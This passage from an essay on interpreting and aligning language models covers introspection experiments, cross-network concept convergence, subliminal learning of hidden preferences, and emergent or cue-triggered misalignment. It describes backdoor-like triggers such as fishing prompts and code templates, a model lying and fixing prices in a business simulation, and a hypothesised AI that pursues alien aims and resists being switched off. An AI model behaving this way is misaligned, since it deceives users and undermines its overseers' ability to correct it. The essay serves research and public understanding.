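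Shone and Dunlap reached a similar view of neurons by looking at what each adds to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once only about 1% of the time or less. Facts were spread over many neurons, but the neurons involved were generally related to the fact. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons chosen for the purpose detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as a detector trained on examples.

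Other researchers doubt that this amounts to understanding a model. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda, of the DeepMind team, disputes Cammarata's claim. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. The two sides may partly be talking about different things, since someone could describe every neuron accurately and still not know how thousands of them together produce a plan or an argument.

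Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its aims. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explained that the team used to concentrate on understanding networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more attention to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason is that people investigating a model's misconduct often need to know what it was "thinking" at the time. Another is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

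Both companies have chosen to answer particular questions about a model first. We normally do the same with people, since we can find out why a neighbour draws the curtains without a full account of her brain. These decisions do not show that a complete explanation is impossible, and the DeepMind team say they cannot rule out that more ambitious work would succeed.

### Asking a model about its own states

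Researchers can also ask a model what is going on inside it. They can test its answers more easily than a person's, by adding something to the model's internal state and seeing whether the model reports it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), and Anthropic presents the paper on its *Transformer Circuits Thread* as evidence that models can introspect on their internal states.

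In one trial, Lindsey recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activations for a text in capital letters and for the same text in ordinary type, and took the difference to get a vector for something like shouting. Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it, added the vector to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything. The model answered that it seemed to detect a thought related to loudness or shouting. It gave this answer before the vector had visibly affected its output, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own text.

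At the best setting, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named only about 20% of the injected concepts, but it hardly ever reported one when there was none. That success rate is still far better than guessing, because the model had to name each concept without a list to choose from.

In another of Lindsey's experiments, on intentions, the researchers made it look as though Claude had answered "bread" where the word made no sense. When they asked about it, Claude usually said it was an accident. But if they had injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, Claude was more likely to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for it. Claude seems to have consulted some trace of its earlier state, as it would have to for a real report. The reason it gave was still false, like its claim to have carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59.

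Later experiments gave mixed results. Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, reproduced the 20% figure with a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But the model's performance collapsed when they changed the question, for example by asking it to pick the concept from several options. It was better at judging how strong an injection was, choosing the right level out of four with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that other open models could also detect injected concepts, and traced the ability to the training that follows text prediction.

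An ability that disappears when someone rephrases the question is not much like human introspection. A person who notices a pain in her foot can usually also pick "foot" from a list. The experiments show that a model's statements about itself sometimes depend on the states they describe and are not always copied from the way people talk about their minds, but they don't show that there is anything it is like to be in those states. According to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic research from April 2026 found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that causally influence its outputs. But a representation of fear could affect what a model writes without the model feeling afraid.

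Researchers can also train a model to describe activations. In work published in December 2025, they trained a language model, called an "activation oracle", to take in activations and answer questions about them in English. They knew what text the training activations came from, so they could check the answers. When they tested the oracle on questions it had not trained on, it could often name a secret word that another version of the model had learned to hint at but never reveal.

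Adults teach a child to talk about pain in a similar way, since they can see when the child is hurt. In this limited sense, people and models already share a practice of describing activations. But the researchers can correct only the answers they can check, and *the pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that a model which puts activations into words may make up the thoughts it reports. The risk is greatest for the states researchers most want to know about, because they have no other way to identify them.

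## Whether networks trained separately form the same concepts

A model's reports about its own states would be easier to check if researchers could expect a network to have roughly the same concepts as people. Some researchers expect this because networks and people learn about the same world. If learning about that world leads every good learner to the same concepts, a shared world could substitute for a shared form of life. Davidson's interpreter also relied on a shared world, but she could watch the speaker react to it.

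### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that some abstractions are natural, meaning that very different minds will tend to arrive at them. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out when one agent can be sure that another has the information needed to express the first agent's concepts.

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two things they can observe, X₁ and X₂. Each uses a hidden variable to explain why the two are connected, but Alice's variable may differ from Bob's. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated parts of the gas in a container, and Alice's variable, Λ, is the temperature. It meets two conditions, at least approximately:

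1. Once Alice knows the temperature, learning about one part tells her nothing more about the other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
2. She can work out the temperature from either part alone: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell proved that if Alice's variable meets both conditions, Bob's variable determines it, however he explains the connection. Each part of the gas reveals the temperature, so the two parts have it in common, and Bob's variable has to account for everything they have in common. He might do this by recording the state of every molecule in the first part. He would then have no concept of temperature, but he could calculate it. No weaker conditions would guarantee that Bob's variable determines Alice's. For example, if Alice could not work out her variable from the first part alone, Bob's record of that part would not determine it.

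The proof also allows for small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The side that comes up more often in the first batch nearly always does so in the second, so it nearly meets the second condition. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch, compared with 1 bit for a fair toss.

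This doesn't solve Quine's problem about reference. If Alice's variable is whether a rabbit is present and Bob's is whether undetached rabbit parts are present, each can calculate the other's, which is all the theorem guarantees. The theorem also assumes that the two agents already agree in their predictions and in how they divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. Many connections have no hidden variable that meets both conditions. When one exists, the agents still have to find out which of their words stand for it.

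### How to compare two networks

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging. They reported that as image models and language models get larger, the two kinds of model measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways. They suggested that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, and named the hypothesis after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

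Nobody can compare two networks number by number, because they may have different numbers of activations, and the first activation in one has nothing to do with the first in the other. Researchers instead compare how each network arranges the same items. They give an image model some pictures and a language model the captions, then list the k nearest neighbours of each item in each network. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

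score = average over all items i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

Huh and colleagues used k = 10, so a photograph of a lighthouse scores 0.3 if three of its ten nearest pictures have captions that are among the ten nearest to its own caption. They tested 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, for which two unrelated networks would score about 0.01. An image model and a language model typically score about 0.135 on these pictures, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. This is well above chance but far from full agreement, so the argument for convergence rested mainly on the tendency of more capable language models to score higher.

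### Translating between the codes of text models

A stronger test is whether someone can translate from one network's code into another's. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for models that turn a whole text into one list of numbers, called an embedding, which computers use to search for similar texts. They had a million embeddings from one model and a million from another, made from different texts, so the translator never saw the same text in both codes. They trained it to meet several demands at once:

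- A second network, trained to spot translations, should be unable to tell them from real embeddings in the target code.
- Translating an embedding into the other code and back should return roughly the original.
- The distances between translated embeddings should resemble those in the target code.

To test the translator, the team embedded a new text with the first model, translated that embedding, and checked whether the nearest of the second model's embeddings was the one for the same text. There were usually 8,192 candidates, or 800 for tweets. The table covers pairs of models built on different underlying networks.

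| Test | Correct text ranked first |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers like those in training | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% |
| To or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images | 0–72% |

Without translation, such pairs matched almost no texts in the first test. The translated embeddings were also fairly close to the correct ones, with cosine similarities of 0.74 to 0.92 across all pairs of text models in this test. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For some pairs, another program could recover information about the contents of up to 80% of a sample of company emails from the translated embeddings alone.

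The method needs a lot of data. In one test, with a million embeddings from one model but only 10,000 from the other, the translator ranked the correct text first 1% of the time. With 50,000, it did so 81% of the time. Training was also unstable, so the team kept the best of several attempts.

This is impressive evidence that the models arrange texts in similar ways, but it does not show that the world alone caused the similarity. The models all learned from human writing, which records what people notice, compare and care about as well as what the world is like, so they indirectly shared much of our form of life. The same kind of method might fail on sperm whale codas even if whales and people perceived the same world.

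### What remains after correction for chance

Comparing a model trained on pictures with one trained on text is a better test, although people also chose what to photograph. The evidence from such comparisons has become weaker. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can look more alike merely because they are larger. Measures that compare the whole arrangement of items give unrelated networks higher scores when the networks have more activations per layer. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, so deeper networks have more chances for a lucky match.

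To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, recalculated the best match, and repeated this many times. If s is the real score and τ is the level that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. With a real score of 0.40 and a τ of 0.30, the corrected score is only 0.14.

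They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models. The correlation between the language model's ability and its similarity to the image model fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of the whole arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by shared neighbours. As the language models became more capable, the paired networks increasingly had the same neighbours for each item, but not the same distances between items.

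Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be another vehicle because the collection contains nothing closer. In a larger collection, the image model may pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. When the team increased the collection to 15 million items, the score for agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections, so the fall was not simply a fault of the measure.

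The score of 0.008 is still far above chance in such a large collection. Agreement also held steady regardless of the collection's size when the team counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours. The two kinds of model seem to group items into similar broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions increased agreement, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions explains only part of the mismatch. Koepke and colleagues compare the models to animals that each live in their own perceptual world, and mention Wittgenstein's lion. The comparison with the lion goes too far, because agreement about broad categories is roughly what an interpreter needs to get started.

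*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement between networks beyond close neighbours. For each network, the team found the shortest set of links that joins all the items, then counted the links that two networks had in common. This overlap remained after they corrected for chance, and it generally grew with the models' size. When they also required the links to have similar lengths, agreement fell and the trend flattened.

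*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) observes that there is still no consensus on what networks would be converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) notes that similar internal structure is not enough to show that networks represent the same thing. Two image classifiers could arrange photographs of wolves in snow identically even if one had learned to detect wolves and the other had learned to detect snow.

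### Concepts and purposes

A follower of Wittgenstein could object that creatures in the same world can have different concepts, because they divide it up according to what they do. The wood sellers who charge by the area a pile covers, for example, handle the same kind of logs as we do. *Wittgenstein's Language Games and the Critique of the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post that GPT-4 wrote with feedback from Chris Leong, makes a version of this objection. It argues that we should not expect all minds to converge on one set of abstractions, because the meaning of words depends on social practices that vary and change.

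Wentworth replied that the hypothesis is about concepts rather than words, and that one word can stand for different natural abstractions in different contexts. This accounts for the different meanings people give to words like "family", but doesn't address the claim that purposes decide which concepts a creature forms. Another commenter accepted that claim and pointed out that many purposes are shared. Most things that last have to model the world in ways that help them last, so they may need some of the same concepts. The commenter expected a weak version of the hypothesis to be true, but thought we have too few examples of minds without human influence to know how far convergence goes.

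Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also allows an agent's purposes to affect its concepts. It applies to agents who both predict X₁ and X₂, and what an agent predicts depends partly on its purposes. Bob doesn't need a concept like temperature if nothing he does depends on how the gas behaves. The objection is weaker for agents who predict the same things, because the theorem then limits how different their concepts can be.

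Separately trained networks may be less likely to form the same concepts of values than the same concept of temperature. One commenter expected the hypothesis to fail for moral concepts because there might be infinitely many valid moralities. Another replied that agents could use the same concepts to state norms and still disagree about which norms to adopt.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Some information seems to pass easily only between closely related networks. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Their basic experiment, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe it, has four steps:

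1. Researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They train a student, a copy of the same original model, on the remaining numbers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

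The student often says "cat", but how often depends heavily on the training. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats. Students named the cat 3% of the time when training could change all their weights, and 87% of the time when it could adjust only a very small add-on to the weights. Nief and colleagues had concluded that the effect is an artefact of such add-ons, but Feng's team found that larger add-ons also pass on the preference, given enough data and a suitable learning rate.

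The effect can also depend on small details of the conversation. In one of Nief's experiments, a student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when the conversation began with the same standard instruction as in its training, but in 13% when there was no opening instruction.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector added to the teacher's activations. The vector makes the teacher talk more about cats, an effect people can understand, but it also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, in a way that depends on that network's particular weights. Training a copy of the network to reproduce those numbers pushes its activations in much the same direction, so the copy becomes fond of cats too. When the team removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the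 numbers, copies trained on them acquired almost none of the preference.

A different network has different weights, so the same numbers should not push it towards cats. Early experiments suggested that the student had to start from the same model as the teacher, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found exceptions in small models. The study compared students of biased teachers with control students, which had learned from an unbiased model's numbers. The table gives the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did. For those students, it also gives the median amount by which their probability of naming the animal exceeded a matched control's.

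| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

The first four rows cover the Pythia family of models. The effect doesn't require a common origin, but it is much stronger with one. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

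Tang and colleagues also found that part of the signal is just how often the teacher used each number. They replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random at the same frequencies, and these still passed on 40–92% of the preference in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. A person could detect by counting that the teacher used some numbers unusually often, but would have no reason to connect them with cats.

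Subliminal learning shows that a common origin can matter even where no practice fixes a meaning. A near relative picks up something from the numbers that an outsider misses, because the link between the numbers and cats comes from the weights that teacher and student share. This does not support the shared-practice argument, since the link does not depend on a practice. The student acquires a preference from the numbers, and nothing suggests that it understands them as being about cats.

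Preferences also pass between unrelated models through ordinary written answers, even after researchers remove the answers that refer to the preference. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found that people and language models can often spot subtle traces of the preference in the remaining answers. An outsider can detect these traces because the signal is partly in the meaning of the text.

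People can also learn what the numbers convey if they have a copy of the model the teacher started from. They can train the copy on the numbers and then ask it about animals. This works only if they ask about the right subject in the right setting. Someone who trained Nief's student but left out the opening instruction when questioning it would have seen little sign of wolves in its answers.

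## Aligning a system that was trained and not brought up

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Developers who want a model to be honest or considerate choose its training examples, but they cannot tell what it will learn from them. For example, a student network can acquire a preference for cats from lists of numbers that look harmless to anyone who reads them.

Parents have no complete list of what honesty requires either. They praise a girl for owning up to a broken window and scold her for blaming the dog, and they expect her to know years later that she shouldn't pad an expense claim, although nobody ever mentioned expense claims. The worry about AI is that this works only because the girl is human:

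1. People pass on values mainly through examples and correction.
2. Any finite set of examples and corrections fits many ways of going on.
3. Children mostly go on as their teachers intended because they share human reactions, such as shame at being caught and sympathy for someone who is hurt.
4. A trained network does not share those reactions.
5. Therefore a network could agree with its teachers on every example and still go on differently in a new case.

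The pupil who wrote 1004 after 1000 illustrates the second premise. His teacher noticed at once, but a system that manages money or gives medical advice might do a lot of harm before anyone realised it had learned a different rule from the one intended.

The argument shows that a network could go on differently, not that it will. Much depends on the fourth premise. A language model has presumably never felt ashamed, but it learned from the writing of people who had, and it may have learned how such people go on. Researchers can test this by training a model on a narrow set of examples and seeing how it behaves in other cases.

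### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they gave the finished model further training. In each of the 6,000 training examples, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and argued for eradicating humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

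Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and was reasonably coherent, which excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rate of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance.

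Betley's team also trained models on two other sets of examples. One had the same requests but secure code. The other had the same insecure code, but the users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a computer security class. Neither set made the models broadly misaligned.

Bad advice has a similar effect to insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and several other subjects. After training on the wrong car advice, the model told someone who needed money fast to rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which more often led to absurd or satirical answers that the team did not count as misaligned.

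Wang's team also trained a model with rewards, giving it a higher score when its advice was wrong. A score contains much less information than a written answer, but the misalignment still appeared. They suggest that training can easily produce general malice because the network may already represent it.

### A villain from the training text

In these results, the model can seem to continue the examples in an alien way. Its trainers gave it examples of code, and it began to praise dictators, which no teacher would have expected.

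The model may instead have generalised from the examples in a recognisably human way. Someone who hides security holes in a stranger's program is probably careless or malicious, and malicious people do other bad things too. If a lecturer asked for the holes, though, writing them suggests only a wish to help.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, develop this reading into a general account of AI assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a network learns from its training text to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one users talk to. Training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it.

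A calculation with invented numbers shows why the request matters so much. The odds that the Assistant is malicious, after one more example, are

new odds = old odds × P(answer | malicious) / P(answer | honest).

Suppose a malicious programmer hides a security hole in half of their answers, and an honest one accidentally leaves one in 1% of theirs. Each example with a hole then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so four examples would raise odds of one in a million to about 6 to 1. If the user had asked for the hole, both programmers would nearly always supply it, and the odds would hardly change. Training doesn't literally perform this calculation. If it did, 6,000 examples would have made malice practically certain, and one might expect more than 20% of the answers to be harmful, though even a malicious programmer can answer many questions harmlessly.

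Marks and colleagues compare training on the two sets of insecure code to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. They also describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then gave the number of US states as 38. This makes sense if the examples led it to write as someone from the nineteenth century.

Researchers have found support for this account inside the networks. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's features before and after training on bad advice. A feature they named "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. Amplifying it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Some reasoning models that had learned to give bad advice referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. To find where such features come from, Vetter, Kaczér and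 colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated them and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026).

Nadaf investigated whether the pattern was there before the harmful training. He had a model read the same answer twice, once after an introduction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Since only the introduction changed, the difference in the answer's activations reflected the described speaker. This difference was similar across four unrelated subjects, including code and sport. When Nadaf removed this speaker pattern from the activations throughout training on bad examples, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference.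 However, removing the speaker pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its examples, so the intervention may have blocked more than a change of character.

If the account is right, the fourth premise of the argument is partly wrong, because the model did not need to share human reactions to continue its examples as people might. It had learned from text which traits tend to go together in a person. This is only partly reassuring, because the kind of person it settled on was not the one its developers wanted.

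### Cues that no teacher would think of

Later experiments make the models look less human. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish and contained poison and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when the team changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

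They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the usual questions with and without an instruction to answer in a template that looked like code.

| Model | Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, usual questions | Misaligned answers, code template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
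| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who asked only the usual questions would have concluded that these models were safe, much as the teacher was satisfied with the pupil's numbers up to 1000. Further training on good examples helped but did not fully solve the problem. Wang's team found that about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment in their tests. Dubiński's team gave GPT-4o 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code, and it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the template.

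The comparison with teaching is also less clear than it first seemed. GPT-4.1 models that learned to write insecure code for teaching gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When the question came with a note saying that the user was preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of their answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o. In Nadaf's smaller model, training on insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and training on the same code for teaching produced them 4.5–8.0% of the time, so the legitimate purpose did not help.

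Some of the cues are very strange. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on harmless answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Throughout this training they instructed the model, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", so that it would not take on the character at other times. Afterwards, some copies often gave their name as Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters, provided the question had the same unusual formatting as in training. A person who understood that instruction would be unlikely to treat it as a cue to take on the character.

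Others doubt how much the experiments reveal about character. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes misaligned models that seemed to recover almost immediately after a few good examples, but the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers corrected for this, the models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models and thirteen sets of training examples for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination. They found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways, and they conclude that nobody has yet explained why such narrow training has such broad effects.

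On this evidence, therefore, comparing misaligned models to people explains what the models say better than when they say it. A villain who recommends robbing a bank is familiar, but one who becomes dangerous mainly when asked to write inside a code template is not. Still, people also behave differently at work and at home, and a model may learn separate characters for separate settings.

### Sucralose and alien aims

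Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect training to produce aims much stranger than a film villain's. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers grow AI systems rather than building them piece by piece. Training strengthens whatever inside the network leads to good scores, and many different aims could produce those scores.

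Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who ate energy-rich food, and it gave them a taste for sweetness. For most of human history, sweet food usually provided energy. Then people invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI trained to please its users could likewise end up wanting something that merely accompanied pleased users during training, and that it would pursue that thing without pleasing users once it had the power to do so. In their view, a very capable system would know what its developers had meant but would have no reason to care.

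This worry is stronger than the one about the pupil, who thought he was doing what his teacher wanted. It also applies to a machine we can understand, because an AI's aims might leave no room for us even if we could translate them into English.

Yudkowsky is not reassured that language models learn from human text. He has compared a model to an alien actress, who can learn to predict exactly what a drunk would say without getting drunk. A network could likewise learn to predict what kind people would say without becoming kind. Marks and colleagues discuss a similar picture, in which the network is a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant character as a mask and has goals of its own. In a contrasting picture, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant without having any goals. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour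 the Assistant character explains, and whether this will change as developers train models in new ways.

The experiments on emergent misalignment confirm that training can instil tendencies nobody asked for, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict. But the tendencies that appeared were mostly ones that people had already written about, as Marks and colleagues would predict. Marks and colleagues also describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations, which was bad behaviour but easy for any economist to understand.

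The comparison with evolution has an important weakness, because developers can examine a model and retrain it. Natural selection had no such way to detect and correct early humans' liking for sweetness rather than energy. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that this helps only if developers recognise the wrong aim in time, and existing methods explain only part of what happens inside a large model. Today's evidence also comes mainly from systems that people could test and switch off. It is less informative about a system powerful enough to prevent this, because such a system would have options that never arose in its training, as sucralose never arose in our ancestors' diet.

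### Principles written for a machine to read

Since examples can mislead, developers also write down how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values. It said that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI regards the first as the foundation.

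*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on two ways a model can go wrong when interpreting instructions. If it follows them only literally, it fails in cases the person giving them did not foresee. If it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", it replaces the person's judgement with its own. In OpenAI's example, the model may tell a user that they might later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

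*Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on character. In it, Anthropic says it generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and that it wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to construct any such rules itself. Anthropic does list a few things Claude must never do, but it tries to explain its reasons even for these, because it wants Claude to understand them and ideally to agree. It compares Claude to an experienced senior professional who does not need a checklist. Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the document is 84 pages long and written mainly for Claude to read.

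Both companies assume a lot of shared understanding. OpenAI assumes that a model can tell from context what a person is trying to do, and that it will draw the line between helping and interfering roughly where people do. This is close to Grandy's principle of humanity, except that the machine has to interpret the human. Anthropic assumes this too, and also that what counts as a reason for its staff will count as one for Claude. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic who led the work on the constitution, told Axios in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that there is "a kind of shared ethics across people and cultures". People everywhere, for example, dislike being manipulated. But even if people share an ethics, it does not follow that Claude shares it.

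More explanation cannot guarantee agreement. Wittgenstein's wood sellers, who priced wood by the area a pile covered, might have continued to do so after hearing every objection. Instructions for applying a principle can also be interpreted in different ways. Human professionals have the same problem with their codes of conduct, but they manage because they have spent years working with clients and with colleagues who object when they make mistakes. A model's training provides some correction of this kind, though usually on tasks chosen in advance.

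The constitution may work without persuading Claude. Marks and colleagues suggest that it describes a new kind of character, which later training can bring out. They cite experiments in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the training text made assistants behave better, and adding descriptions of harmful ones made them behave worse. On this account, a story about an honest machine could have some of the same effect as an argument for honesty.

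Anthropic's aim that Claude should be able to construct the rules itself suggests a test. Researchers could leave one rule and its explanation out of a model's training, describe the situation the rule was for, and see whether the model arrives at a similar rule. Success would be good evidence that the model had understood the reasons for the other rules. Researchers would still have to check whether it follows the rule when nobody has asked about it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have finished this work. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) ("OpenAI rebuilds its guide for AI models"), OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is looking for new training methods.

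### An alignment strategy from Wittgenstein

The philosophers José Antonio Pérez-Escobar and Deniz Sarikaya have tried to derive alignment methods directly from Wittgenstein's remarks on rules. They start from the claim that people have an alignment problem with one another. A rule alone never determines how to apply it, and people mostly apply rules the same way because they have similar psychology and share social groups and a culture. The two philosophers call a machine aligned if it does what people expect, regardless of whether it has values.

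One approach is to make the instructions more precise, as programmers do when they prove mathematically that a program has some property. This helps, but present systems are too complex for such proofs, and people disagree even about how to apply formal rules. Adding exceptions has a similar problem. A machine told to pack as many oranges as possible into a box might squash them. We could forbid squashing, or add the juice to a list of things to preserve, but we would never finish listing what we had taken for granted.

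They therefore propose three ways of training machines on rules as people actually use them:

- The machine observes people giving and carrying out commands in many situations, together with information about those people's psychology, groups and culture.
- The machine carries out commands itself, and trainers from different backgrounds tell it only whether the result was satisfactory, without explaining why.
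- Developers make different systems for people with different backgrounds, instead of one system for everybody.

Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya acknowledge that their methods still need experimental testing. The work on emergent misalignment supports their emphasis on context, though it was not designed to test their methods. The same code could have very different effects depending on who asked for it and why. The experiments with fish recipes and code templates also support the idea of training a system in many situations.

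Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya's ban on explanations looks like a mistake. They argue that an explanation would give the machine more words to misapply. But a verdict without an explanation leaves even more open to interpretation, and Wang's team produced broad misalignment using only scores. In Betley's experiment, the users' statement that they wanted insecure code for a class seems to have prevented most of the misalignment. Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya could count this statement as context, but then it is hard to see why the trainer's reasons shouldn't count too.

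Their account of machines also fits language models poorly. They hold that machines process symbols by fixed formal steps, and so cannot reconsider a rule in a new situation as people do. Their example is the order "leave the room and do not leave the room". A person, they say, might take this as a request to leave mentally but not physically, whereas a machine would need further definitions. A current language model can suggest that interpretation without those definitions. Its calculations follow fixed steps, but the result depends on everything in the conversation.

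Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya are more convincing about new situations. They imagine a chess player who knocks over some pieces during a one-minute turn and has to put them back. The rules may not cover whether the time spent putting them back counts. The players can argue and make a new rule, but until they do, there may be no right answer for a machine to have learned. If an AI system acts alone in such a case, the trouble is that we had not yet decided what we wanted, rather than that the system misunderstood us. Good judgement, which OpenAI and Anthropic want their systems to have, does not remove this problem, though a system with good judgement might stop and ask.

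### Shanahan on meeting other minds

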